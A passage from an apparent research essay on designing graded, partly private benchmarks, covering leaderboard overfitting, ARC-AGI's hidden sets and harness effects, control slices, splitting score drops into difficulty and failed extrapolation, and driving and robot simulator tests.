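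Both methods need changes for a graded test. Thresholdout uses a gap between training and hidden scores as a sign of overfitting, which makes sense only if both sets come from the same distribution. Nearly every vehicle controller would show a gap with seven obstacles on the road, even without overfitting. A designer could instead use Thresholdout to compare the public test with hidden scenarios of the same kind. The Ladder protects a single score, but a graded test produces one for each difficulty level, and ten such scores reveal far more about the hidden scenarios than one average. It seems best to give developers only an overall result while they work and the scores for each level at the end.

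None of these defences hides general facts about the test, the kind of knowledge that methods exploited on VQA-CP. Developers who guess from a low private score that the hidden scenarios include icy roads can add icy roads to training without copying any of those scenarios. A private set is therefore safe only if developers rarely use it, even with these defences.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

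Actual contests seem to have much less overfitting than the attack shows is possible. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions, using the difference between public and final scores as a measure of overfitting. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while final scores stalled, but in nearly all of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two rose together.

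The best entries were slightly more affected. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of the top tenth were about one percentage point higher than their final scores. Many contests also had more small differences between public and final scores than chance would produce, though with hundreds of thousands of test examples even a negligible difference can be statistically significant.

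One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who check only whether their latest version is well ahead of their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. The tests were also large. In the four contests with the most submissions, the public tests ranged from 3,171 to 530,455 examples.

These results do not transfer directly to graded tests. Kaggle normally divides the hidden examples at random, so both parts have the same distribution, and Roelofs and colleagues leave distribution shift out of their study. Among the exceptions they found, one contest had a split that was not properly random, another had about 4,000 test examples that were all brain recordings from just seven people, and a third had a public test of only 90 examples. The private part of a graded test also differs from the public part, in this case on purpose, and is often small. Kaggle's record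 is therefore a good reason to expect similar scores on a public slice and on new scenarios from the same slice, but it is not evidence about scores on the harder slices.

### Hidden tasks from a familiar distribution

ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, shows how hard it is to choose which tasks to keep private. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the public tasks should not help with the private ones.

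The public and private sets of ARC-AGI-1 were not matched for difficulty. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, tested five models, and all of them did worse on the semi-private set than on the public one. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test models that run on other companies' computers.

| Model | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% |
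| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

The models may have scored lower on the hidden tasks because they had picked up something about the public tasks in training, or because the hidden tasks were harder. Claude lost more than twice as many points as o1-preview, although their public scores were almost the same. Harder tasks alone would not obviously explain that difference, but chance might.

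Version 2, released in March 2025, was harder than version 1. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve a task, up from 30. Over 400 untrained participants tried the tasks to make sure that people could solve all of them. The best of 15,154 entries in the 2025 Kaggle contest scored 24% on the private set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2026 contest, whose results were announced on December 4, the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

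By then the foundation had concluded that hiding the tasks was no longer enough. Its technical report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how developers can prepare a model for a test without seeing it. They ask a model to invent tasks like the public ones and solve them, check the answers automatically, train on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. Millions of invented tasks can cover the range of possible tasks so densely that the hidden ones closely resemble tasks the model has trained on, and it barely needs to adapt to anything new. The foundation believes this happened to versions 1 and 2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

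ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though its instructions neither mentioned ARC-AGI nor gave the colour code. Its training data must have included ARC-AGI material. The result is at best suggestive evidence that the model trained on millions of imitation tasks, because it could have learned the code from public tasks and discussions of them.

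The reasoning is sound even if the accusation is wrong. Secrecy protects particular tasks, but if the hidden tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones, developers can generate as many similar tasks as they like. The report concludes that private sets will have to come from a different distribution than anything public.

### The harder private set of ARC-AGI-3

Version 3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a few available actions, but no instructions or stated goal. Each environment has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

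| Set | Environments | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, and companies whose models it tests over the internet |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation and a few partners; used for the Kaggle contest |

Version 2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas version 3 has more than four private environments for every public one. The public environments are easier and serve only to demonstrate the format. The private ones are deliberately much harder for both people and AI, and their rules overlap little with those of the public ones.

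An in-house studio built the environments and screened them in several ways. To check for novelty, the studio tested whether one program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the pair was probably too similar. To limit lucky wins, it required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although it accepted some on the easy opening levels.

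It then tested 414 candidate environments on 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each environment, with no instructions and only one attempt each. An environment could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

The foundation describes the result as "100% solvable by humans". At least one person did solve each environment, but that doesn't mean a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives counts for the public environments that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the environment r11l solved it, but only two out of 14 solved bp35. The entry rule is also quite lenient, since an environment that only one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of passing a test with ten people. The rule guarantees that a task is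 possible but does little to equalise difficulty within a set or between sets.

To score each level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the AI's number and squares the result, with a cap for unusually efficient play. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A score close to zero can therefore come from failing levels or from solving them with far more actions than people needed. Later levels count more toward the score.

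### What a score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on

At launch, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private set. Six months later, one scored 99.9%. The scores in between are easy to misread because the model, the set, and the harness all vary at once. The harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game.

| Date in 2026 | System | Harness | Set | Score |
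|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps reasoning, summarises old context | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
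| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from a better model, since the harness and the set were the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared 7.8% with 99.9%, although those scores came from different harnesses.

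The harness matters so much because it determines what the model remembers. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigated the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. The model therefore had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, the score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

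The provider adapter in the later tests gives models the same kind of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at several levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. This comparison is fairer than the headline one. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, it still scored 96.7%, according to TNW. A model that forgets what it has learned wastes actions rediscovering it, and squaring the efficiency makes the resulting differences in score larger.

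The foundation had defended its plain harness by arguing that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help designed for a particular test. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this argument with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses with access to only three public environments, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the environment TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. The report presents this as clear evidence that gains on environments the researchers had seen do not carry over to unseen ones.

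That conclusion is too strong. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three environments the researchers had worked with, and the harness carried over to TR87 but failed on BP35. BP35 is one of the hardest public environments for people, so it may have been too hard for the model, whatever the harness had been designed for.

Results from a harness that contains strategies for these games should not count towards a measure of general ability. Memory is different, because it gives the model no information about the rules of any game. Astra's adapter score seems a reasonable measure of whether the whole system can learn an unfamiliar game, while the standard score is better for comparing models under the same restrictions. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended the standard settings in July as making comparisons fair. After the Astra results, ARC Prize decided to publish both scores.

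The harness can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that does not name the harness, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to 97.72%.

Scores on the public set mean much less. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public environments by replaying human solutions. TNW reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness that raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.2% to 100%. But the 30.2% is from the semi-private set and the 100% is from the public one, so the increase cannot be credited to the harness alone.

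In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what it has observed, and uses it to plan. Their best score of 99% also depended on retries. Whenever one model scored below 80 on a game, they ran another model and kept the higher score. They used the test scores to choose which games to retry, which would be impossible in a final test that allows only one attempt.

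To test a company's model on the semi-private set, the foundation has to send every frame of every game to the company's computers, which it acknowledges carries a small risk of a leak. Limiting submissions does not remove this risk, because testing exposes the games themselves. The fully private set avoids the problem because entrants' software runs offline, but this excludes models that companies do not release, including the strongest ones.

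The offline results still make a leak a less likely explanation for the high scores elsewhere. The winning entry in the 2026 Kaggle contest scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, a compressed open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. It scored 75.56% on the leaderboard that Kaggle shows during the contest. If it was eligible for the final ranking, its score there must have been at least three points lower. With at most 55 environments, chance alone could explain that drop. These entries were built for the contest, so they are not evidence of general ability in the foundation's sense, but they show that a system can do well on hidden games without having seen them.

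### Control slices

The private set of ARC-AGI-3 is both hidden and harder, so a model could score lower on it because its training included material about the public games or because the hidden games are more difficult. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. The sets are also small enough for luck to matter. If scores on individual environments had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between averages over 25 and 55 environments would have a standard error of almost five points, nearly as large as the 5.5-point drop.

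Comparing the AI with people does not establish whether its score fell because the hidden environments are harder. The human baseline counts only people who finished a level, so if eight out of ten get stuck, it is based on the other two. The share of people who solved each hidden environment would be more useful. If people's success rate fell as much as the model's between the public and hidden sets, greater difficulty would be enough to explain the model's fall. The foundation has already collected this information and could publish averages without revealing any game.

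A more direct remedy is to put a control slice in the private test. The surest way to match it to the public test is to split one pool of scenarios randomly between the two, as Kaggle does. With handmade games, a designer could pair environments that similar numbers of people solved, then publish one of each pair at random. The designer should mix the control scenarios in with the harder ones and run them with the same harness, so that they differ from the public slice only in being secret.

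Suppose a vehicle controller succeeds in 90% of public scenarios with five or six obstacles but only 40% of private scenarios with seven or eight. If it also succeeds in 89% of new private scenarios with five or six obstacles, overfitting to the public scenarios accounts for almost none of the 50-point fall. The extra obstacles cause the rest, either because they make the task harder for any controller or because this one cannot extrapolate. If it instead succeeds in only 60% of the new scenarios, 30 points of the fall occur without any extra obstacles. A fuller calculation can then separate the effect of greater difficulty from the effect of failing to extrapolate.

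Control slices have to be large to be useful. At a success rate of about 90%, the difference between two slices of 1,000 scenarios has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. With 55 scenarios in each, it is 5.7 points, so moderate overfitting could go unnoticed. Large slices are hard to build for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, whose studio tested 414 candidate environments to get 135.

Scenarios are much easier to produce when a simulator generates them. The Graph Neural Networking Challenge 2021, run by the Barcelona Neural Networking Center, asked entrants to predict delays in simulated computer networks. The training networks had 25 to 50 nodes (the points where links meet), and the validation and final test networks had 51 to 300. Entrants could check during development whether their models worked on larger networks, but the rules did not allow them to train on those networks. Since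 both tests covered the same sizes, the final test worked like one large control slice. A drop in performance from validation to the final test would suggest overfitting to the validation networks, while a drop from training to validation would point to the change in size or to something that changed with it. Larger networks also had longer paths and faster links, so finding the cause would require slices that change one property at a time.

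Entrants had already encountered every network size used in the contest's final test. A graded version could limit validation to networks of up to 150 nodes and use the full range in the final test. The final networks with 51 to 150 nodes would then be the control slice, and those with 151 to 300 would test extrapolation to sizes that developers could not have tuned for.

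## Separating difficulty, overfitting and failure to extrapolate

Control slices isolate the effect of overfitting to the public scenarios. Separating greater difficulty from failure to extrapolate requires a score for each rung and a second model for comparison.

### Why one average is not enough

An average score depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the system. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, imagine an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. If the testers add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it passes them all, its score rises to about 95%, though it navigates no better. The average on a graded private test can be distorted in the same way because the test deliberately includes easy scenarios.

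An agent's average score also predicts its success on individual trials poorly. Burnell and colleagues studied how 68 agents from a competition performed on 99 simple tasks of fetching a reward in an open arena. When they used each agent's average to predict its success on held-back trials, they were wrong 33.6% of the time. The error fell to 20.6% when the predictions also used the reward's size, its distance and whether it lay in front of the agent. Two of the agents had similar averages, but one did well whenever the reward was large and close, while the other's failures followed no clear pattern. The first agent would be safer to use on tasks within its limits, because its successes are predictable.

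A graded test should therefore report the score, the number of scenarios and the standard error for every difficulty level, including the easy ones. Kordi and colleagues warn that a benchmark of only very hard problems, such as AIME, gives little information about easier ones, because training on hard questions often made their models no better, or even worse, at easy questions. If readers need a single figure, weighting all levels equally at least prevents levels with more scenarios from counting more.

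### Splitting a drop into its parts

Suppose a vehicle controller that trained on one to four obstacles succeeds in 95% of new scenarios with one to three obstacles, but in only 50% with seven or eight. To find out why, the evaluators train a full-range reference model, which is the same kind of controller trained on one to eight obstacles. Write R for the score of the restricted controller and F for the score of the reference model. Adding and subtracting F(easy) and F(hard) gives

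$$R(\text{easy})-R(\text{hard}) = [R(\text{easy})-F(\text{easy})]+[F(\text{easy})-F(\text{hard})]+[F(\text{hard})-R(\text{hard})]$$

The F terms cancel, so the equation holds for any scores. If the reference model scores 0.94 on the easy slice and 0.80 on the hard one, the drop of 0.45 splits as follows.

| Part of the drop | Calculation | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(easy) − F(easy) | 0.95 − 0.94 | 0.01 | Advantage of training only on easier scenarios |
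| F(easy) − F(hard) | 0.94 − 0.80 | 0.14 | Intrinsic difficulty |
| F(hard) − R(hard) | 0.80 − 0.50 | 0.30 | Failure to extrapolate |

About two-thirds of the drop comes from failure to extrapolate. The simpler measure, the difference in error between two distributions ($E_Q - E_P$), would have combined this failure with intrinsic difficulty.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, uses the same kind of comparison. In one dataset, the task is to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs from countries absent from the model's training. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so even a model trained on those regions might score lower there. *WILDS* therefore also reports results for a second model, trained on a mixture that included photographs from the test countries. It scored 63.3% on the test countries,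 while the original model scored 49.6%. Both scores come from the same countries, so the gap of 13.7 points can't be due to one test being harder. On satellite images from later years, the same comparison gave 48.6% with the mixed training set and 32.3% without it.

The reference model should differ from the restricted one only in the range of its training scenarios. WILDS typically replaced some training examples instead of adding more, so that both models trained on about the same amount of data. For a graded test, the evaluators should train the reference model themselves, because giving developers its training data would reveal what the private test contains.

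"Intrinsic difficulty" here means difficulty for this kind of controller. The reference model might fail on a fifth of the hard scenarios because its design is poor, or because those scenarios have no safe path. A planner with complete information about every obstacle could help identify the impossible ones. If the reference model also scored close to zero on the hard slice, we would learn almost nothing about extrapolation from the comparison, because the restricted model could hardly score any lower.

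The split also depends on the scale. In logits, the same drop divides into 0.19, 1.37 and 1.39, so difficulty and failure to extrapolate are about equal. Scores near 100% have little room to move, and logits give changes there more weight than percentage points do, as with the change from 0.94 to 0.80. Percentage points are better for counting crashes, while logits are better for comparing drops that start from different scores.

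### How many scenarios the comparison needs

Suppose the restricted controller scores 0.72 on the public slice with five or six obstacles and 0.66 on the matching private control slice. With *n* scenarios in each slice, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times0.28}{n}+\frac{0.66\times0.34}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.426}{n}}$$

| Scenarios in each slice | Standard error | Gap of 0.06 in standard errors | 95% interval for the gap |
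|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.033 | 1.8 | −0.004 to 0.124 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 2.9 | 0.020 to 0.100 |

The gap could be chance with 400 scenarios, but with 1,000, overfitting is the likely explanation, provided the two slices match. To detect a true six-point gap 80% of the time, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, each slice needs about 930 scenarios. A three-point gap would need four times as many.

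*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test of language models. That calculation assumes that two models answer the same questions, which reduces the number needed because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Using the same scenarios for R and F also makes their comparison more precise. With 400 hard scenarios, the standard error of the 0.30 gap is 0.032 if R and F are tested on different scenarios, and 0.025 if they are tested on the same ones and their results have a correlation of 0.4. A test for overfitting can't gain precision this way because the public and private slices contain different scenarios by design.

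These formulas assume independent scenarios. If a generator places obstacles in ten ways on each of 100 roads, a controller that can't handle one road may fail all ten scenarios on it, so the 1,000 scenarios provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would. Evan Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Reporting many rungs also produces false alarms. If a designer checks ten independent control slices at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks overfitted by luck is 40%.

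If the reference model scores 0.87 with five or six obstacles, the restricted controller's failure to extrapolate already lowers its score there by 0.21 (0.87 − 0.66). With seven or eight obstacles, this loss grows to 0.30 (0.80 − 0.50). The controller's fall from 0.72 on the public slice to 0.50 on the hardest one therefore consists of 0.06 from overfitting (0.72 − 0.66), 0.07 from greater difficulty (0.87 − 0.80) and 0.09 from worse extrapolation (0.30 − 0.21).

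### Choosing a model without hard validation data

Developers usually train many versions of a system and keep the one with the best validation score. If they are not allowed to use hard scenarios for this, they need another rule. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three rules for choosing a version, using DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers left one domain out of training at a time. These are the results for ordinary training, which only minimises the average error.

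| Data used to choose the settings | Average accuracy on the left-out domain |
|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 67.0% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of a trial run | 63.8% |
| Examples from the test domain itself | 68.9% |

Choosing by left-out training domains gives lower accuracy overall, mostly because of one artificial dataset of coloured digits, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. On the other six datasets, average accuracy fell from 69.5% to 68.7%.

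Whether a training method appears to work can also depend on the selection rule. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to make models rely only on cues that hold in every domain. On the coloured digits, it did no better than ordinary training (51.8% against 52.0%) when the researchers chose settings using the training domains, but it did better (70.2% against 58.5%) when they used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. They do not accept selection on the test domain as valid benchmarking, and ask researchers to label such results clearly and limit access to the test data. In their own experiments, they allowed 20 queries per method.

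Under all three rules, none of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that the gains reported before DomainBed came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz more cautiously credited their strong baseline partly to a larger network and more varied training images, and thought that some competing methods might improve with the same changes. DomainBed also has weaknesses. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the usual definition of the task doesn't address networks pre-trained on other data, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that standard benchmarks of this kind are no longer hard enough for large models.

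Developers can hold out a difficulty level in the same way as a domain. They can train trial versions on one to three obstacles, choose the settings that work best with four, and then retrain on the full permitted range. This assumes that whatever helps a controller go from three obstacles to four also helps it go from four to eight. The assumption can fail, as it did for the maze network that solved most 33×33 mazes and no 59×59 ones. A public test with five or six obstacles gives developers a better guide. WILDS splits its satellite images in a similar way, using those from before 2013 for training, 2013 to 2015 for choosing settings and 2016 onwards for testing.

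### Why one training run is not enough

Two runs of the same training program that start from different random weights can produce systems that agree on easy scenarios but not on hard ones. In *WILDS*, the gap is largest for recognising toxic comments, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy. For detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, the standard deviation was 6.4 points.

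Adding test scenarios does not reduce this variation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of six points, the difference between R and F has a standard error of almost five points with three runs of each, and 2.7 with ten. A gap of 0.30 would be clear in either case, but a gap of 0.05 would not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, including the search for good settings, because a lucky search can also raise a method's score. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

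### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that ordinary test scores often predict scores on unfamiliar data, which would make some of this effort unnecessary. They evaluated over 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data from the training distribution against its accuracy on shifted data. They put both axes on a probit scale, which uses the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution to stretch accuracies near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line. For CIFAR-10 and four other sets of photographs with the same kinds of labels, the line explained over 99% of the variation. Changing the type of model, its settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

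A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. The task is to tell two classes apart from noisy measurements. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the classes in a random direction. If there are many measurements, then for any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

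With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 82% after the shift, and one with 99% gets about 95%. Every classifier loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. On the tumour images, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that models with better ordinary accuracy sometimes did worse after the shift, both on the tumour images and on four of five other datasets. In such cases, developers who choose models by ordinary accuracy will miss the ones that do best after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one cause as the combination of wrong labels in the training data and many features irrelevant to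 the task.

Averaging can also create the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examined 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training. Ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over all the images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Models that did better on ordinary images therefore tended to do worse on most of the new ones. An algorithm had searched for images that would produce a negative correlation, which makes the result less surprising. But the researchers checked it on models that the search had not used. They also found that picking the most misclassified images gives only a weak correlation, so difficulty alone can't explain the result. The effect varies a lot, and on one dataset of photographs and drawings the largest such subset was only 6% of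 the images.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most leading benchmarks show the line because their shifts don't penalise models for relying on shortcuts, even though the benchmarks were meant to test for that reliance. The designer of a graded dataset can check for this problem by plotting many controllers' easy scores against their scores on each harder rung. If the points fall on a tight line, the harder rung still measures how far scores drop, but it barely changes the controllers' ranking. The designer also fixes the rungs before seeing any scores, which avoids the doubt that comes with searching for a subset.

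### Reading the pattern of scores

The table gives invented private-test scores for three controllers trained on one to four obstacles. Controller A is the one from the earlier calculations.

| Slice | Reference model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 obstacles | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 obstacles, friction 0.7–0.8 (hole) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 4 obstacles | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
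| 5–6 obstacles | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 7–8 obstacles | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

A and C have the same average over the five slices, 0.78, although they need quite different repairs.

A's scores decline smoothly, and faster than the reference model's. A smooth decline often means that a system has roughly the right method but makes errors that add up. If every step of a calculation is equally likely to go wrong, plotting the logarithm of the score against the number of steps gives a straight line. A bend in that line at the training limit would suggest that something else goes wrong there. If the reference model's scores declined as fast as A's, training on harder scenarios would be unlikely to help, and the developers would need a better kind of controller.

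B's performance drops sharply just past its training limit. The reference model passes the same scenarios, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the drop. B probably learned a rule that works only up to four obstacles, for example by keeping track of no more than four. The evaluators can test this by training another copy on up to five obstacles. If the drop moves to six, the training range is the cause. If it stays at five, they should look for a fixed limit elsewhere, such as the number of objects that the vehicle's sensors can report.

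C fails only in the hole. It handles eight obstacles elsewhere, so the two in the hole aren't too many, and the reference model's 0.95 shows that this range of friction isn't unusually hard. C probably fails because it treats the missing range as a special case. It may have learned separate behaviours for slippery and dry roads and switch badly between them. Training it on a few scenarios from inside the hole might fix this, but adding harder scenarios would not.

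### When no full-range model is available

Sometimes nobody can train the reference model, because hard training data don't exist or training is too expensive. The drop in score then gives only a wide range for the effect of failure to extrapolate. If a model scores 0.50 on the hard slice, failure to extrapolate could have lowered its score by anything from 0 to 0.50, because a reference model could have scored anywhere from 0.50 to 1.

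If training both models at full size is too expensive, the evaluators can train small versions and assume that the gap between them is similar at full size. If they lack training data for hard scenarios, they can measure extrapolation inside the range they do have. A copy trained on one to three obstacles serves as the restricted model, and the ordinary controller, trained on one to four, serves as the reference. The difference between their scores with four obstacles directly measures the performance lost one step past the restricted model's training limit, but it doesn't show how fast that loss grows with more obstacles.

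Another option is to estimate difficulty from other systems' results, as Kordi and colleagues did by applying item response theory to thousands of language models. Suppose other controllers' results show that the hard slice is 1.4 logits harder than the easy one. A controller that scores 0.95 on the easy slice should then score about 0.82 on the hard slice, and a score of 0.50 would point to a failure to extrapolate. This works only if the other controllers trained on the full range. If their training also stopped at four obstacles, the difficulty estimate would include their own failures to extrapolate, and the tested controller would seem to extrapolate better than it does.

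People do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and on newer test sets built to imitate it, while models trained on CIFAR-10 do worse on the newer sets. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on a different collection of photographs, so the models' training should not have favoured either test. These models also lost accuracy on the newer sets, but less than the models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder for current models, though not for people.

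## Graded tests for driving, games and robots

A vehicle controller influences the situations it meets, whereas a model that classifies photographs has no influence over which photograph comes next. If the controller brakes late, it reaches the next junction at a higher speed and closer to the car in front than a more careful controller would. The designer of a graded test chooses where each run starts, but the system's own actions determine much of what follows.

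Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, build this into their definition of success for robots. It is the probability of reaching the goal within a time limit, taken over the runs that the robot's own policy produces. (A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.) Written out, the probability of one run is

$$\rho(s_0)\prod_t q(a_t\mid o_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states, *q* is the policy that picks action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and *P* is the physics that leads from one state to the next. The designer controls ρ and, in a simulator, *P*, but not *q*.

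A controller can therefore reach situations during training that the designer tried to exclude. Suppose a designer removes every training run that starts above 20 metres per second. A controller that learns by trial and error can still accelerate to 25, so its training covers speeds that the designer thinks were excluded. In the test, a controller that never exceeds 15 avoids the high-speed emergencies it was supposed to face. Controllers that learn by copying people, by contrast, have few examples of recoveries because good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb. One small steering error can then take the controller into situations that its training hardly covers.

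A designer can check for this by logging how often the system entered the held-out region. If it entered in 50 of 1,000 runs, the test contains only 50 relevant runs. Starting runs inside the region increases that number and allows a fairer comparison of controllers that would otherwise have entered the region in different ways.

### Early tests in simulators

In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced an open driving simulator and tested three controllers on four increasingly difficult tasks. They trained the controllers in one town and four kinds of weather, and also tested them in a second town and two new kinds of weather. These are the success rates of the controller that copied human drivers.

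| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| One turn | 89% | 90% | 59% | 48% |
| Navigation | 86% | 84% | 40% | 44% |
| Navigation among cars and pedestrians | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |

New weather made almost no difference, while the new town halved success at navigation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to training that covered several kinds of weather but only one town. The new weather was also fairly familiar. Training included daytime rain and clear sunsets, so soft rain at sunset was a new combination of familiar conditions.

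Success fell in the new town even though its navigation routes were shorter, averaging 360 metres versus 770 in the training town. Without a reference model trained in both towns, we can't tell how much of the fall came from harder streets. Unfamiliar conditions can even be easier. A second controller, with separate modules for vision, planning and steering, completed 80% of navigation runs in the training weather and 94% in the new weather, because its vision happened to work better there.

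The success rate also leaves out collisions, which the simulator logged without ending the run. On the hardest task, the copying controller's success rate roughly halved in the new town, but the distance it drove between collisions with fixed objects fell from 5.4 kilometres to 0.4.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) criticized this benchmark for testing mostly lane keeping and right-angle turns, and introduced a successor, NoCrash, that focuses on reactions to moving objects. CARLA now has at least ten towns. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), some studies still use the two original towns and others use later ones, so "urban driving in CARLA" can refer to quite different tests.

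Procgen (2020), a collection of games with generated levels, varies the number of training levels and measures the gap between scores on those levels and on new ones. The new levels come from the same generator, so the gap measures overfitting to the training levels and is weak evidence about extrapolation. In CausalWorld (2020), a simulated robot moves blocks, and each physical variable has one range for training and a separate range for testing. Obstacle Tower (2019) makes each floor harder than the last and keeps some visual themes out of training.

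An agent climbing a tower gets few attempts at the hardest floors because it must clear the lower ones first. If it clears each floor with probability 0.8, it reaches the tenth in only 13% of runs. Starting some runs on the higher floors would fix this. ARC-AGI-3's games have the same problem because their levels are also played in order.

### Robot arms that repeat what they practised

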